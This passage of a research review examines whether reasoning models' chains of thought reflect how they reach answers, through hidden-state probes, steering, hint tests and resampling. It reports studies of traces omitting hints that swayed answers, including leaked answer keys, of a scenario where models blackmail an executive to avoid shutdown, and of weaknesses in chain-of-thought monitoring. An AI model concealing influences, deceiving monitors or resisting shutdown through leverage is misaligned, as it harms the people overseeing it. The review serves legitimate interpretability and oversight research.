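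The slope is weaker evidence than it seems, because it could fall below 1 even if false facts did no harm. With only about ten traces of a kind, the measured share of right answers can be far from the true share, and random error like this on the horizontal axis flattens a fitted line.

*Thinking to Recall* includes another calculation that avoids this problem. For each question, it takes the average accuracy of all traces that contained facts, and then of only those whose facts were all correct. This restriction raised average accuracy from 30.2% to 31.3% on SimpleQA-Verified and from 58.4% to 59.8% on EntityQuestions. The first group includes the second, so the difference is smaller than it would be in a direct comparison between traces with and without factual errors. Still, such small gains suggest that most of the large gaps in the table come from the difficulty of the questions.

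A more convincing test would be to insert a false fact into an otherwise unchanged trace and see whether the answer changed. Without that test, a false fact might only be a sign that recall was already going badly in that run. Selecting traces with verified facts also has limited practical use, since a system that can search the web to check the facts could usually look up the answer.

Longer reasoning doesn't necessarily lead to more made-up answers. *PhantomBench* (2026) tests models in cases where there is no knowledge to recall, and reasoning models made up answers more often than other models. But GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, did so less often at its medium reasoning setting than at its low one. Some of its longer traces exceeded the output limit, which makes the two settings harder to compare.

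### Useful traces that derive nothing

In a sound solution to the problem about Henry's bicycle trip, the written steps lead to 25, and a reader can check each subtraction. A trace that helps a model recall a name may contain no such steps. The names of three band members may be the reason the model answers "Bobby Paterson", but they don't justify that answer. Readers would find the trace useless if they looked for an argument in it, and would trust it too much if they took the list as evidence for the answer.

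The replacement experiments are also limited because they show what other text can do in place of a trace, but not how the original trace produced the answer. Filler was enough to produce the right year for Pennington, but this doesn't prove that the model's original trace worked only as filler. Restating the question might also have helped.

Models also don't seem to write the best traces for recall by default. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* reports that adding "think step-by-step" to the prompt raised the accuracy of four reasoning models on factual questions by an average of 0.8 points. The same words lowered the mathematics scores of three of them, perhaps because those models already reasoned well there. But GPT-5.2 improved by 1.2 points on mathematics, more than its gain on TriviaQA, so the contrast isn't consistent across models.

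Training made a much bigger difference. Reinforcement learning that rewarded GPT-OSS-20B for correct trivia answers raised its accuracy from 60.1% to 70.0% on TriviaQA and from 30.7% to 34.9% on Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries. The average trace on Natural Questions grew only from 94 to 107 tokens, and the researchers didn't find the reasoning consistently better. The trained model often just stated the right answer earlier.

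Much of the improvement may also have had little to do with the traces. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) trained three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters to answer factual questions without a trace, again rewarding only correct answers. They removed test questions about facts that appeared in the training data. Accuracy rose by a relative 27% or so, and Llama-3.1-8B went from 30.2% to 46.4% on Natural Questions. A majority vote over 32 answers from the models before this training gave only a small part of the gain, and prompting those models to reason step by step helped less than training did.

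Training mainly made rare right answers more likely, since the untrained models nearly caught up with the trained ones when given 256 samples per question. Some of these answers had been very rare. The trained models used greedy decoding to get 6–13% right on questions whose right answer had never appeared in 128 samples before training, though better guessing could explain part of that. On SimpleQA, where the untrained models were right only about 4–5% of the time, training made almost no difference.

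A model can therefore use a reasoning trace to recall a stored fact that it misses when answering directly, and training can let it recall some of those facts without a trace. Running the trained GPT-OSS-20B with reasoning off would show how much of its ten-point gain on TriviaQA depends on what it writes before the answer.

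## Reading the answer from hidden states before the trace states it

Reinforcement learning on trivia questions often moved the right answer closer to the start of a model's trace, which suggests that some of the reasoning before it had been unnecessary. Several studies from 2026 looked for such reasoning in unaltered traces. Researchers tried to read a model's eventual answer from its hidden states while it was still writing, and compared the result with what the text had revealed so far.

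*Inside-Out* used probes to find facts that a model almost never states. In most of the newer studies, the probes predict an answer that the model later gives. These probes can therefore show that the hidden states contain an answer before the model writes it, but not that they contain answers the model never writes.

### Following an answer through a trace

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, studied two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. The models answered multiple-choice questions from GPQA Diamond and from MMLU-Redux, an easier test of general knowledge. The researchers cut each trace at many points and used three methods to predict the model's final choice from the part before the cut:

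- A probe combines the hidden states of all the tokens so far, giving more weight to some than to others.
- Forced answering ends the reasoning at the cut and makes the model choose one of the four letters immediately.
- A monitor, in this case Gemini 2.5 Flash, reads only the text and says which option the trace is leaning towards, if any.

The probe has to combine many tokens to work. On DeepSeek-R1's MMLU-Redux traces, it was right 88% of the time on average, while a linear probe that was given one token at a time was right 32% of the time, not far above the 25% expected from guessing.

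One question was about what people meant by the term "New World Order". Before DeepSeek-R1 had written any reasoning, the probe gave option B a probability of over 90%. The model then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's prediction stayed the same. Boppana and colleagues call this kind of reasoning performative.

On a question about Python 3, by contrast, the probe first predicted an answer that would have been right in Python 2, and its confidence rose to 90% as the trace went through the options. At step 38, a difference between the two versions came up in the trace, and both the text and the probe switched to another answer.

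To measure the overall mismatch, Boppana and colleagues compared how quickly each method gained accuracy as the trace got longer. They took the slope of each accuracy curve at intervals of 5% of the trace and averaged the differences between the slopes. An average near zero means that the answer becomes readable from the text about as fast as it does by other means.

| Model and test | Probe compared with monitor | Forced answer compared with monitor |
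|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU-Redux | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, MMLU-Redux | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, GPQA Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

On MMLU-Redux, the probe was accurate from the beginning, and the monitor caught up later. On GPQA Diamond, DeepSeek-R1's probe and monitor improved together, as one would expect if the model was still working out the answer. The difference between the two tests is much smaller for GPT-OSS, whose rate on GPQA Diamond is about half its rate on MMLU-Redux. The researchers trained the probes only on MMLU-Redux, and GPT-OSS's probe did poorly on GPQA Diamond. The probe's training can't be the whole explanation, though, because forced answering needs no training and gave a similar result.

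A rate of 0.417 doesn't mean that 42% of the reasoning was for show, because these rates are not shares of traces. They also depend on the monitor's instructions, which were not to solve the question and not to name an option until the text favoured one. The monitor therefore scores badly early on, even when a reader who knew the subject could easily predict the answer.

A forced answer at the start of a trace is an answer without reasoning, so on MMLU-Redux, DeepSeek-R1 would usually have given the same answer without a trace. Smaller models needed their traces more. For a version with 1.5 billion parameters, the probe's accuracy started near chance and improved sharply only in the second half of the trace.

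### Stopping early and turning back

If the answer is available early, a program can stop the model once the probe is confident enough and use the probe's prediction. Boppana and colleagues report that this saves up to 80% of tokens on MMLU-Redux and 30% on GPQA Diamond with similar accuracy. The savings and accuracy depend on the confidence required. For DeepSeek-R1, stopping at 95% confidence on MMLU-Redux saved 68% of tokens and kept 97% of the original accuracy. On GPQA Diamond, stopping at 80% confidence saved 50% of tokens and also kept 97% of the original accuracy.

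The researchers also looked at places in a trace where the model backtracks, reconsiders or reports a sudden insight. These were less common when the probe was confident throughout, which suggests they are not only a habit of style. In DeepSeek-R1's MMLU-Redux traces, they made up 2.0% of steps when the probe's confidence never fell below 90%, and 4.5% otherwise. For GPT-OSS, the figures were 5.3% and 9.6%.

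Backtracking therefore tends to accompany uncertainty, but Boppana and colleagues overstate this when they say it occurs "almost exclusively" in traces with large shifts in the probe's prediction. It was still about half as common in the confident traces. It also didn't reliably occur near a shift. In DeepSeek-R1's MMLU-Redux traces, reconsiderations were about twice as common in the ten steps after a shift as elsewhere, but not on GPQA Diamond. A reader who sees "wait" can't assume that the model's preferred answer is about to change.

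### When the answer stops changing

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, forced an answer after every sentence of a trace. On MATH-500, GPT-OSS-20B's confidence typically jumped 4.6 times as much at one sentence as at any other. They call this sentence the commitment boundary. Gemma 4 usually reached it after 13–23% of the trace and GPT-OSS-20B after 43–68%.

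Scalena and colleagues found that the boundary's position depended more on the model than on the difficulty of the task, whereas Boppana and colleagues found a strong effect of difficulty. The choice of questions may explain the disagreement, because Scalena and colleagues left out every trace for which the model could already answer correctly without reasoning. Such traces make the reasoning on MMLU-Redux look so performative.

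To find out whether the text after the boundary matters, they changed numbers in GPT-OSS-20B's traces on AIME 2025. The table shows how often the answer stayed the same:

| Share of numbers changed | Changes before the boundary | Changes after the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The later text clearly matters less, but Scalena and colleagues' claim that it has "little to no impact" is too strong. When they changed half of the numbers in the later text, more than a quarter of the answers changed. The comparison is also uneven, because when they damaged the early text, they removed everything after it, including any check that might have caught the error.

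*On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) reports that in nearly all the models it tested, the average probability of the final answer kept rising until the end of the trace, and takes this as evidence that the models were using their reasoning. This seems to conflict with an early boundary, but an average over many traces can rise smoothly even if each trace has a sudden jump, as long as the jumps come at different points.

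### Choices that are readable before any reasoning

Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, gave models a request and a list of software tools, and trained linear probes to predict whether the model would call a tool. At the end of the prompt, before the first reasoning token, the probes for Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B had an AUROC above 0.90 on both tests. Their performance dipped early in the trace, at about the 5% point, and was almost perfect by the end. The early and late predictions agreed more than 80% of the time.

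This choice often depends on whether the list contains a suitable tool, so it is not very surprising that it is predictable. A probe might detect that such a tool is available before the model has made any choice.

The researchers therefore tried to change the choice by steering, which means adding a fixed vector to a model's hidden states as it runs. Their vector was the average difference between the states before tool calls and those before other replies. At the strongest setting, it reversed between 11% and 79% of choices, depending on the model, the test and the direction of the change. A vector from an unrelated task reversed no choices.

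In one case, a user asked Qwen3-4B to play "Baby Shark", and the only tool was a volume control. Without steering, the model replied that it couldn't play the song. With steering, the trace still noted that the request wasn't about volume, but it concluded that the right action was to set the volume to 100. On one test, two AI judges agreed on how to classify 58 cases in which steering had pushed Qwen3-4B into a tool call. In 53 of them, the trace relied on invented facts, settings or user wishes to justify the call.

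This is good evidence that the vector influences the choice, but it doesn't show that the model had chosen before it began to reason, because the researchers kept adding the vector while the model wrote its trace. On the same test, steering towards a tool call worked in 62% of cases with reasoning and 29% without it, so much of the effect may have come through the trace.

David (2025), in *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, instead predicted whether the model would get a maths problem right. A linear probe predicted success with an AUROC of 0.84 after Qwen3-8B, decoded greedily, had generated only four reasoning tokens. David concludes that the model assesses its own chances of success very early.

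The probe may be partly detecting how hard each problem is. Half of the 1,500 problems came from the two easiest levels of the MATH collection, where the model was right 85.1% of the time, and half from the two hardest, where it was right 32.1% of the time. Predicting correctness only from which half a problem came from would give an AUC of about 0.77. But the probe also had an AUC of 0.77 within the easy half and 0.72 within the hard half, so it picked up more than which half a problem came from.

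Some of that extra signal may come from predicting which traces would be cut off, since David stopped every trace at 512 tokens and 566 of them reached that limit. In any case, an early sign that the model will probably succeed doesn't show that it already has the answer. Someone can tell that the problem about Henry's bicycle trip is easy before working out that he rode 25 miles between the stops.

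### The final answer or the next word

A trace that compares several options names them one after another. Just before each name, the hidden states must contain what the model needs to write it, so a probe that finds "Paris" there may have found only the next word. Han, Kim and Jeon tested this objection in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (November 2026).

Researchers used DecisionDepth, a set of artificial problems in which rules pick one of several candidates. They selected traces in which the model named a wrong candidate before it first named the right one, but still answered correctly. They then trained two probes on the hidden state at the token just before that wrong name, one to predict the candidate about to appear and the other to predict the final answer.

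| Model | Next candidate named | Chance | Final answer | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 96.6% | 23.4% | 22.1% | 18.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86.7% | 24.4% | 24.0% | 19.2% |

The probes could read the next name very well but could hardly read the final answer. Their accuracy also depended on timing when Qwen3.5-4B was about to state its conclusion. The probe identified the right name 18.2% of the time sixteen tokens before it appeared, which is about chance, 85.7% one token before, and only 38.9% two tokens after. A researcher who tested only the token just before the name could easily conclude that the model had decided early, when it was only preparing to write the next word.

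Han and colleagues also checked whether their probe could have missed a final answer present in the hidden states. They added a signal for the right candidate to Qwen3.5-4B's hidden states, and at a tenth of full strength this raised the probe's accuracy to 31.7%. So the probe could detect that kind of signal, but the model might encode its final answer in another form.

The result doesn't overturn the MMLU-Redux findings. DecisionDepth problems require reasoning, and Llama-3.1-8B scored no better than chance on them without it, so there was little reason to expect the answer to appear early in its hidden states. The main probes also used only a single token. In DeepSeek-R1, Boppana and colleagues could barely read the final answer from single tokens, even on questions where it was easy to read from many tokens together.

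Han and colleagues found the opposite pattern when they tested Qwen3-8B on MMLU, the test from which MMLU-Redux was made, with a probe that combined all the tokens so far. At points where the next option letter differed from the final answer, the probe for the final answer beat a constant guess by 63 percentage points, compared with 23 for the probe for the next letter. Even before any option had appeared in the trace, the probe for the final answer beat guessing by 40 points. The probe was evidently tracking the model's final answer rather than the correct one, since on 102 questions that the model got wrong, it predicted the model's wrong answer 79.8% of the time and the correct answer 11.5% of the time.

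The model, the task, the probe and the positions all changed between the two experiments, so it is unclear which change reversed the result. Han and colleagues tried to run both models on both tasks with the same method, but the probes for the next candidate didn't train properly on DecisionDepth. All their models were also small, with 4 to 8 billion parameters. The next-word objection is therefore a good reason to run an extra control, but it doesn't explain every early answer.

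### Present, settled and causal

These studies support different claims about an early answer, which are easy to confuse. An answer is present if someone can recover it from the hidden states. The model has settled on it if the rest of the trace is unlikely to change it. The information is causal if changing it would change the answer the model gives. When DeepSeek-R1 answered the Python question, the probe predicted one answer with 90% confidence and the model later gave another. A confident probe prediction therefore doesn't show that the model has settled on an answer.

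Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, define the moment of settling without a probe. For a question with a yes-or-no answer, they calculate how strongly the model would favour "yes" if it had to give its verdict after token *t*:

$$\delta_t = \log P(\text{yes} \mid x_{\leq t}) - \log P(\text{no} \mid x_{\leq t})$$

Here $x_{\leq t}$ is the question and all the text up to that token. A positive δ favours "yes" and a negative δ favours "no". The model counts as settled from the earliest point where δ gives the eventual answer a probability of at least 88% and after which the preference never switches before the verdict. Qwen3-4B-Instruct answered questions such as whether the sum of four numbers was even, in short replies that ended with a verdict. On average it settled 17 to 31 tokens before starting the verdict, including in some cases where the verdict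 was wrong.

This definition can be applied only after the run ends, because the preference could switch before then. It also depends on the exact wording of the two possible verdicts. Steering could move δ slightly, but it rarely changed the preferred answer and didn't reliably change the verdict.

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, show that a model's answer can be predictable before its chain of thought begins and still change if the chain is altered. They asked Qwen2.5-7B, which has no special training to reason, whether sentences contained anachronisms, such as an iPhone at the battle of Iwo Jima. Before the chain began, a probe could predict the model's answer almost perfectly, with an AUC that rounds to 1.000. Replacing the chain with an ellipsis changed only 6% of the answers, so the model seldom needed its reasoning. But replacing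 it with a similar chain that pointed to the opposite conclusion changed 78% of them.

Steering along the probe's direction often reversed answers in the five Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 models that Cox and colleagues tested. In one case, the steered chain included the claim that Lionel Messi was a basketball player and then ended with the answer that the steering was meant to produce. They applied the vector at every token, including the answer tokens, so some of the effect may have come from pushing the model directly towards one answer word.

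The same steering method had almost no effect on GPT-OSS-20B, a reasoning model, even on the anachronism questions, where a probe could still predict the answer with an AUC above 0.9. Cox and colleagues suggest that reasoning models rely more on what they write. This can't be true of every model and task, because Esakkiraja and colleagues steered two other reasoning models. The result may also reflect a weakness in the steering method. In either case, the probe's accuracy was not enough to show that the model used the information the probe detected.

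Han and colleagues also tested whether information present in a hidden state causes the model's final answer. They replaced the hidden state just before one candidate's name with the state from before another candidate's name in the same trace. The model then wrote the other name 70% of the time, but its final answer changed in only 0.5% of cases. They treat this result as exploratory.

None of these tests identifies which factors in the question led to the answer. Experiments with planted hints are meant to do that.

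### A gap within one run

In the bicycle example, the gap is between the greedy chain and other chains that PaLM could have written, while in the "New World Order" example it is between the text and the hidden states of the same run. This second gap is not specific to greedy decoding. Boppana and colleagues sampled their traces, at a temperature of 0.6 for DeepSeek-R1 and 1.0 for GPT-OSS.

Sampling more traces wouldn't reveal this gap directly, just as it couldn't identify the imagined model that fixed its answer before writing anything. Even if DeepSeek-R1 chose B in a hundred traces, we couldn't tell from their text whether B was already present in the hidden states at the start.

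Agreement among samples doesn't imply that the model has the answer before it starts reasoning, either. Qwen3.5-4B solved 98.7% of the DecisionDepth problems, so repeated runs would nearly always agree. Yet at the end of the prompt, Han and colleagues' probe identified the answer no better than chance. The model could reliably reach the right candidate without starting with it in a form the probe could read.

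Rerunning a model greedily from different points in a greedy chain can't show when it reached its answer. If a program cuts the chain at any point and continues greedily, it reproduces the rest exactly. As Zhang, Chen and colleagues point out, the answer will then be the same from every cut, including one before the first word, whether or not the model had reached it by that point. Forced answering avoids this problem by skipping the rest of the chain, but it measures the answer the model would give if stopped there, which may differ from its answer after more reasoning.

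On MMLU-Redux, the answer that the probe finds early is usually the one the model gives at the end. In those cases the model does use the early answer, although the long trace may waste tokens and mislead readers about how the model reached it.

*When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) comes closer to finding unused knowledge within a run. Its experiments copied the hidden state of one token from an arithmetic chain into a second run, where the model had to answer the same question directly. In Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, this often produced the right answer, sometimes even when the original chain had ended in a wrong one. The copied state evidently carried information useful for solving the problem. But the second run computed further with that state, so it may not have contained the finished answer. A long chain also has many tokens to try, so some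 may produce the right answer by chance.

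## Hints and resampling as tests of what a trace reports

Finding a model's answer early in its hidden states doesn't show what led the model to that answer. Nobody has a complete list of the influences on an answer, so nobody can check a trace for every omission. But researchers can add one influence and see whether it appears in the trace. They give a model a multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint that points to a wrong option, such as a remark that a professor favours B. If the model switches to B, the hint probably caused the switch, and a trace that doesn't mention the professor has omitted that influence.

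### Hints that change the answer

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) attributes this method to Turpin and colleagues, who showed in 2023 that biased prompts swayed models' answers without appearing in the models' reasoning. In the same year, Lanham and colleagues instead edited the traces of Anthropic's Claude models by cutting them short, inserting mistakes or paraphrasing the text. They found that the effect on the answer varied a great deal from task to task.

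Chen and colleagues applied the hint test to reasoning models in 2025, using six kinds of hint. By Young's account, when a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's trace included it only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's 39%. Traces that left the hint out tended to be longer, so a trace's length is a poor sign of whether it is complete.

Young ran a similar test on 12 open-weight reasoning models, with 498 questions from MMLU and GPQA Diamond. The models switched to the hinted option 10,276 times, and Claude Sonnet 4, acting as judge, found that the trace openly relied on the hint in 69.7% of those cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and had little to do with model size. It also depended on the hint:

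| What the hint says about the option | Switched answers | Trace relied openly on the hint |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose it in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes it is right | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| A metadata tag lists it as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automated grader expects it | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| It comes from unauthorised access to the answer key | 3,232 | 79.4% |

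The 74.8% that Young found for DeepSeek-R1 is almost twice the figure from Chen and colleagues. Young's hints were more explicit, the model may have changed between the studies, and the two judges may have applied different standards. The choice of judge substantially affects both the rates and the ranking of models. When Young used a keyword search backed by three other models instead of Claude Sonnet 4, the overall rate rose to 82.6%, and Qwen3.5-27B went from 68.3%, seventh of the 12 models, to 98.9%, the highest.

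The test also counts some switches that the hint didn't cause. A model that is unsure of an answer may change it whenever the prompt changes, and will sometimes switch to the hinted option by chance. The test then counts the trace as unfaithful for not mentioning the hint, even though the hint didn't cause the switch.

The results also depend on which text researchers read. In a rough keyword search, Young found references to the hint in about 87.5% of reasoning traces but only 28.6% of final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young describes this as suppression, but the prompt asked the model to select one option, and a short final answer leaves out most of the reasoning before it.

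*Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (Mehta, 2026) reports much lower rates for 11 models tested in December 2025. The models mentioned the hint in 20.7% of trials overall, with GPT-5.2 at 2% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 48.5%. But these figures include trials in which the hint had no effect, where a trace could omit it without misreporting anything.

When Mehta asked the models afterwards whether they had noticed a hint, they said yes 99.4% of the time. Mehta concludes that they had seen the hints and chosen not to report them. But the hint was still in the conversation, so the models could have found it by looking again. An instruction to report any hints raised the reporting rate to 100%, but it also led the models to report hints in 68.2% of questions that contained none.

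A model can follow a simple hint, such as a professor's opinion, without reasoning, so it doesn't need to write anything about the hint. Dhoot and Hao (2026), in *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, compared simple hints with ones that take some working out, as Emmons and colleagues had done with Google's Gemini models. In one of Dhoot and Hao's hints, the answer is the letter numbered (X + D) mod 4, counting from A = 0. X is 23 and D is 3, and (23 + 3) mod 4 is 2, so the hinted option is C.

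One study tested 11 models on GPQA questions that each model got right at least half the time. With simple hints, every model chose the hinted option, without mentioning the hint, more often than it chose the same option when given no hint. The increase was 3 percentage points for GPT-OSS-120B and 38 for GPT-5.5. With hints that required a calculation, the largest increase was 5 points, for Qwen3-32B, and models that followed such a hint usually wrote out the calculation.

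Simple hints may therefore make traces look less informative than they are on tasks where the model needs its trace to reach an answer. But models might also ignore the harder hints because they can't decode them. In another experiment, Dhoot and Hao used puzzles as hints, including some that the models could solve without a trace. Even then, the models mostly wrote out the solution, and they used the hint silently less than 30% of the time for every combination of model and puzzle. Current models seem to write out this reasoning partly by default, and further training could change that.

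### Incomplete or unfaithful

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that the hint test counts incomplete traces as unfaithful. Any account in words leaves out most of what a network computes, so a trace might omit the hint but describe the rest of the reasoning correctly. On three sets of questions, the hint test classed at least 80% of the relevant traces from three small models as unfaithful. Zaman and Srivastava then replaced these traces with three dots. The answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings and in 60% in one, so many of the traces had contributed to the answer without mentioning the hint.

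This shows that the traces mattered, but a trace can matter and still omit something as important as a hint that reversed the answer. The two tests measure different things, and neither is a standard for checking the other. As *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) points out, researchers have only proxies for faithfulness when they don't know the model's actual reasoning.

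Zaman and Srivastava also sampled 128 traces per question and used the pass@*k* formula to estimate how often at least one of *k* traces mentions the hint. With the professor's hint, Gemma 3 4B reached nearly 90% at *k* = 16. They take the increase as a sign that the model's traces are often merely incomplete. But if each trace had only a 13% chance of mentioning the professor, about 89% of sets of 16 would include at least one that did. A mention in one trace doesn't make the others more complete, and a user normally sees only one trace.

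Their other experiment is more informative because it separates two routes from the hint to the answer. Let *x* be the question and *c* the trace that the model writes for it. Let $x_h$ be the question with the hint, and $c_h$ a trace that the model writes for $x_h$ without mentioning the hint. If *p* is the probability of the hinted answer, then, averaged over questions,

$$\text{direct effect} = p(x_h, c) - p(x, c)$$

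$$\text{indirect effect} = p(x, c_h) - p(x, c)$$

The direct effect comes from adding the hint to the question while keeping the old trace, and the indirect effect comes from using the new trace without the hint in the question. With the professor's hint, the indirect effect was statistically significant for all three small models on all three sets of questions. The hint can therefore affect the answer through a trace that never mentions the professor.

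It isn't very surprising that a trace arguing for B leads to B, though. The calculation also treats the trace as a single block, so it can't show where the influence enters.

### Resampling from a chosen sentence

Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Thought Branches* that a single trace is not enough to show which of its sentences affected the outcome, because it doesn't show what the model would have written otherwise. They keep the trace up to a chosen sentence, sample many new continuations from that point, and compare the outcomes.

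To measure a sentence's importance, they cut the trace just before it and sample 100 continuations. They keep the ones that begin with a sentence of different meaning and compare their outcomes with those that follow the original sentence:

$$\text{importance}(S_i) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left[\,p(A' \mid T_i \not\approx S_i)\;\|\;p(A)\,\right]$$

Here $S_i$ is the original sentence, $T_i$ is the new one, and *A* and *A′* are the outcomes with the original and new sentences. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero if they are the same. Suppose the model chooses the first of two actions in 60% of continuations with the original sentence and 50% with replacements. The importance is then 0.5 ln(0.5/0.6) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.4), or about 0.02.

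A low score can be misleading because the model may restate the removed idea later. If a trace about Henry's bicycle trip loses its sentence about the second stop, the model might mention that stop two sentences later and still reach 25. The sentence would look unimportant even though the answer depended on the idea. Macar and colleagues therefore replace the idea each time it returns. Its resilience is the number of times it returns after being replaced. They also calculate a stricter importance score, using only continuations in which the idea never returns.

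Macar and colleagues applied this to a scenario in which an AI email assistant learns that an executive is about to shut it down and that he is having an affair. They collected traces that led to blackmail from four reasoning models. These often contained sentences such as "My primary goal is survival", which disappeared after about one to four replacements. The strict importance of these sentences was only about 0.001 to 0.003. With two possible actions, a score of 0.003 corresponds to a change in the probability of one action from 60% to about 56%. Sentences that set out a plan had more effect. The researchers suggest that the sentences about survival are closer to rationalisations than to causes.

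However, the planned shutdown is in the prompt, so it can still influence every continuation after a sentence about survival is removed. The result therefore shows only that the model doesn't need to write the motive down, and the motive may still play a part.

The same study casts doubt on experiments that edit traces by hand. Handwritten sentences expressing doubt or ethical concern usually changed the rate of blackmail very little. Sentences with similar meanings that the model had produced itself at the same point had much larger effects, and some eliminated the blackmail. Handwritten text often doesn't fit the surrounding reasoning, and the model carries on as before. Tests like those of Lanham and colleagues may therefore underestimate how much a model depends on its trace.

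### How an unmentioned hint changes a trace

To find out where an unmentioned hint takes effect, Macar and colleagues gave MMLU questions to a 14-billion-parameter model based on DeepSeek-R1. The model answered each question 100 times with a hint towards a wrong answer, such as a professor's opinion, and 100 times without one. The researchers selected 40 questions on which the hint made the hinted answer at least 10 percentage points more common. For each question, they chose one trace that ended in the hinted answer but never mentioned the hint.

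For each trace, they then gave the model the question without the hint, followed by the first sentence of the trace, and sampled 100 continuations. They repeated this with the first two sentences, and so on to the end of the trace. The hint could affect these continuations only through the sentences taken from the trace.

The hinted answer usually became more common gradually, without a large jump at any one sentence. Macar and colleagues call this "nudged reasoning" and argue that the hint slightly biases many choices, such as which fact to recall or whether to reconsider, and that these biases add up. Across all their traces, the word "Wait" appeared 30% less often when the hint was present, which suggests the model reconsidered less.

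The rise is gradual partly because of how the traces were chosen. Each one ends in the hinted answer, so that answer has to become common by the end. Traces that drifted to the same wrong answer without a hint would also show a rise, and comparing the two groups would help isolate the hint's contribution. The lack of a sudden jump is more informative, because it counts against the idea that each trace contains one false step that a careful reader could find.

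The experiment measures how much the written text shifts a new run towards an answer. The original run's hidden states may still have favoured the hinted answer from the start, which probes could test.

Macar and colleagues found another influence that traces leave out when they had Qwen3-8B decide whether to interview candidates for an IT job. Each résumé appeared under four different names, suggesting a Black woman, a Black man, a white woman and a white man. Traces almost never mention ethnicity or gender as a reason for such decisions, so a reader of one trace would see no sign of bias.

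For each of eight résumés and each name, they generated 500 traces and sampled one new continuation from every sentence. They then grouped sentences with similar meanings and estimated the effect of each group *C*:

$$\text{effect}(C) = \mathbb{E}_{s_i \in C}\left[p(\text{yes} \mid s_1,\dots,s_i) - p(\text{yes} \mid s_1,\dots,s_{i-1})\right]$$

This is the average change in the chance of an interview when a sentence from the group appears. For example, sentences describing the candidate as overqualified lowered the chance. Sentences that raised it tended to be more common for the Black woman's name than for the white man's, though the correlation was modest (*r* = 0.25).

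Each sentence could be a fair comment on the résumé, and the bias lies in how often the model makes each one. In a regression on which sentences appeared, the sentences accounted for an average of 77.5% of the difference in decisions between the two names. This figure may be too high if some of the sentences merely stated the decision.

### Branching from a greedy trace

Resampling can also show whether a greedy trace ends in the answer its intermediate steps usually lead to. Hammoud, Itani and Ghanem (2025), in *Beyond the Last Answer*, had seven models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters write a greedy trace for each AIME problem from 2024 and 2025. They divided each trace at words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively" and had the model continue from the end of each part. One greedy trace ended in 50, but the most common answer across its continuations was 96, which was correct.

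The most common answer was at least as accurate as the greedy trace's own answer for nearly all models and settings. The largest gain was 13.3 percentage points, or only four of the 30 problems, for a Light-R1 model on AIME 2024 with sampled continuations. In two settings, the most common answer got one or two fewer problems right. The answers from different points varied more when the greedy trace was wrong.

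But the gains may not all come from better lines of reasoning that the greedy trace missed. In half of the experiments, the continuations were greedy too, and should have reproduced the rest of the original trace, but the most common answer was still up to 10 points more accurate. One likely reason is the limit of 8,192 new tokens per run, which left a model continuing from late in a trace with far more tokens to finish than it had in the original run. Changes in formatting where the trace was cut may also have altered the continuation. A comparison with a vote over the same number of independent traces would show whether branching helps.

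Bigelow and colleagues branched at single tokens instead. Besides the question about the actress, they analysed GPT-3.5's answers to about 30 questions from each of seven tasks, sampling 30 continuations for each likely alternative token. Using a statistical test, they found at least one abrupt change in the likely outcome in 63% of answers to a puzzle about joining the last letters of names, 43% on MMLU and 27% on GSM8K. They found none on a coin-flip puzzle.

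Some of these forking tokens look unimportant to a reader. In one GSM8K answer, the most likely result depended on whether the model wrote an opening bracket or the word "by".

The abrupt changes can coexist with the slow drift that Macar and colleagues found, because a hint can influence every step in the same direction, whereas a fork depends on one random draw. The calculations by Bigelow and colleagues may also exaggerate how abrupt the changes are. They weighted each sampled continuation by its own probability, which counts likely continuations twice, so a few of them can dominate the estimate.

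### What resampling can miss

Resampling takes a lot of compute. Bigelow and colleagues used about a million tokens, costing roughly $2, to analyse a single GPT-3.5 text. A reasoning trace can be much longer, and sampling 100 continuations from each of 100 sentences would take 10,000 runs. Macar and colleagues therefore consider their method better suited to analysing traces afterwards than to monitoring a model while it works.

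The results also depend on the sampling settings. In the blackmail study, Macar and colleagues used a temperature of 0.7 and a top-p of 0.95. Other settings would change the probabilities of the alternatives to a sentence, and might change the probabilities of the outcomes that follow them.

More samples don't reveal an influence that affects every sample in the same way. Suppose a hint raises the share of runs that answer B from 10% to 60%. Someone who has only the hinted prompt could draw a thousand traces, resample each one from every sentence, and still not know that the share would be 10% without the hint. Macar and colleagues could measure the effects of the hint and the candidates' names because they knew what to change in the prompt.

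Varying the question can sometimes reveal an influence on the answer that nobody planted. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes work by Arcuschin and colleagues, who found that a model may answer yes both to "Is X > Y?" and to "Is Y > X?". The two traces can't both contain sound reasons for their answers, so something else, perhaps a preference for saying yes, probably influenced the answers, which a reader couldn't tell from either trace alone.

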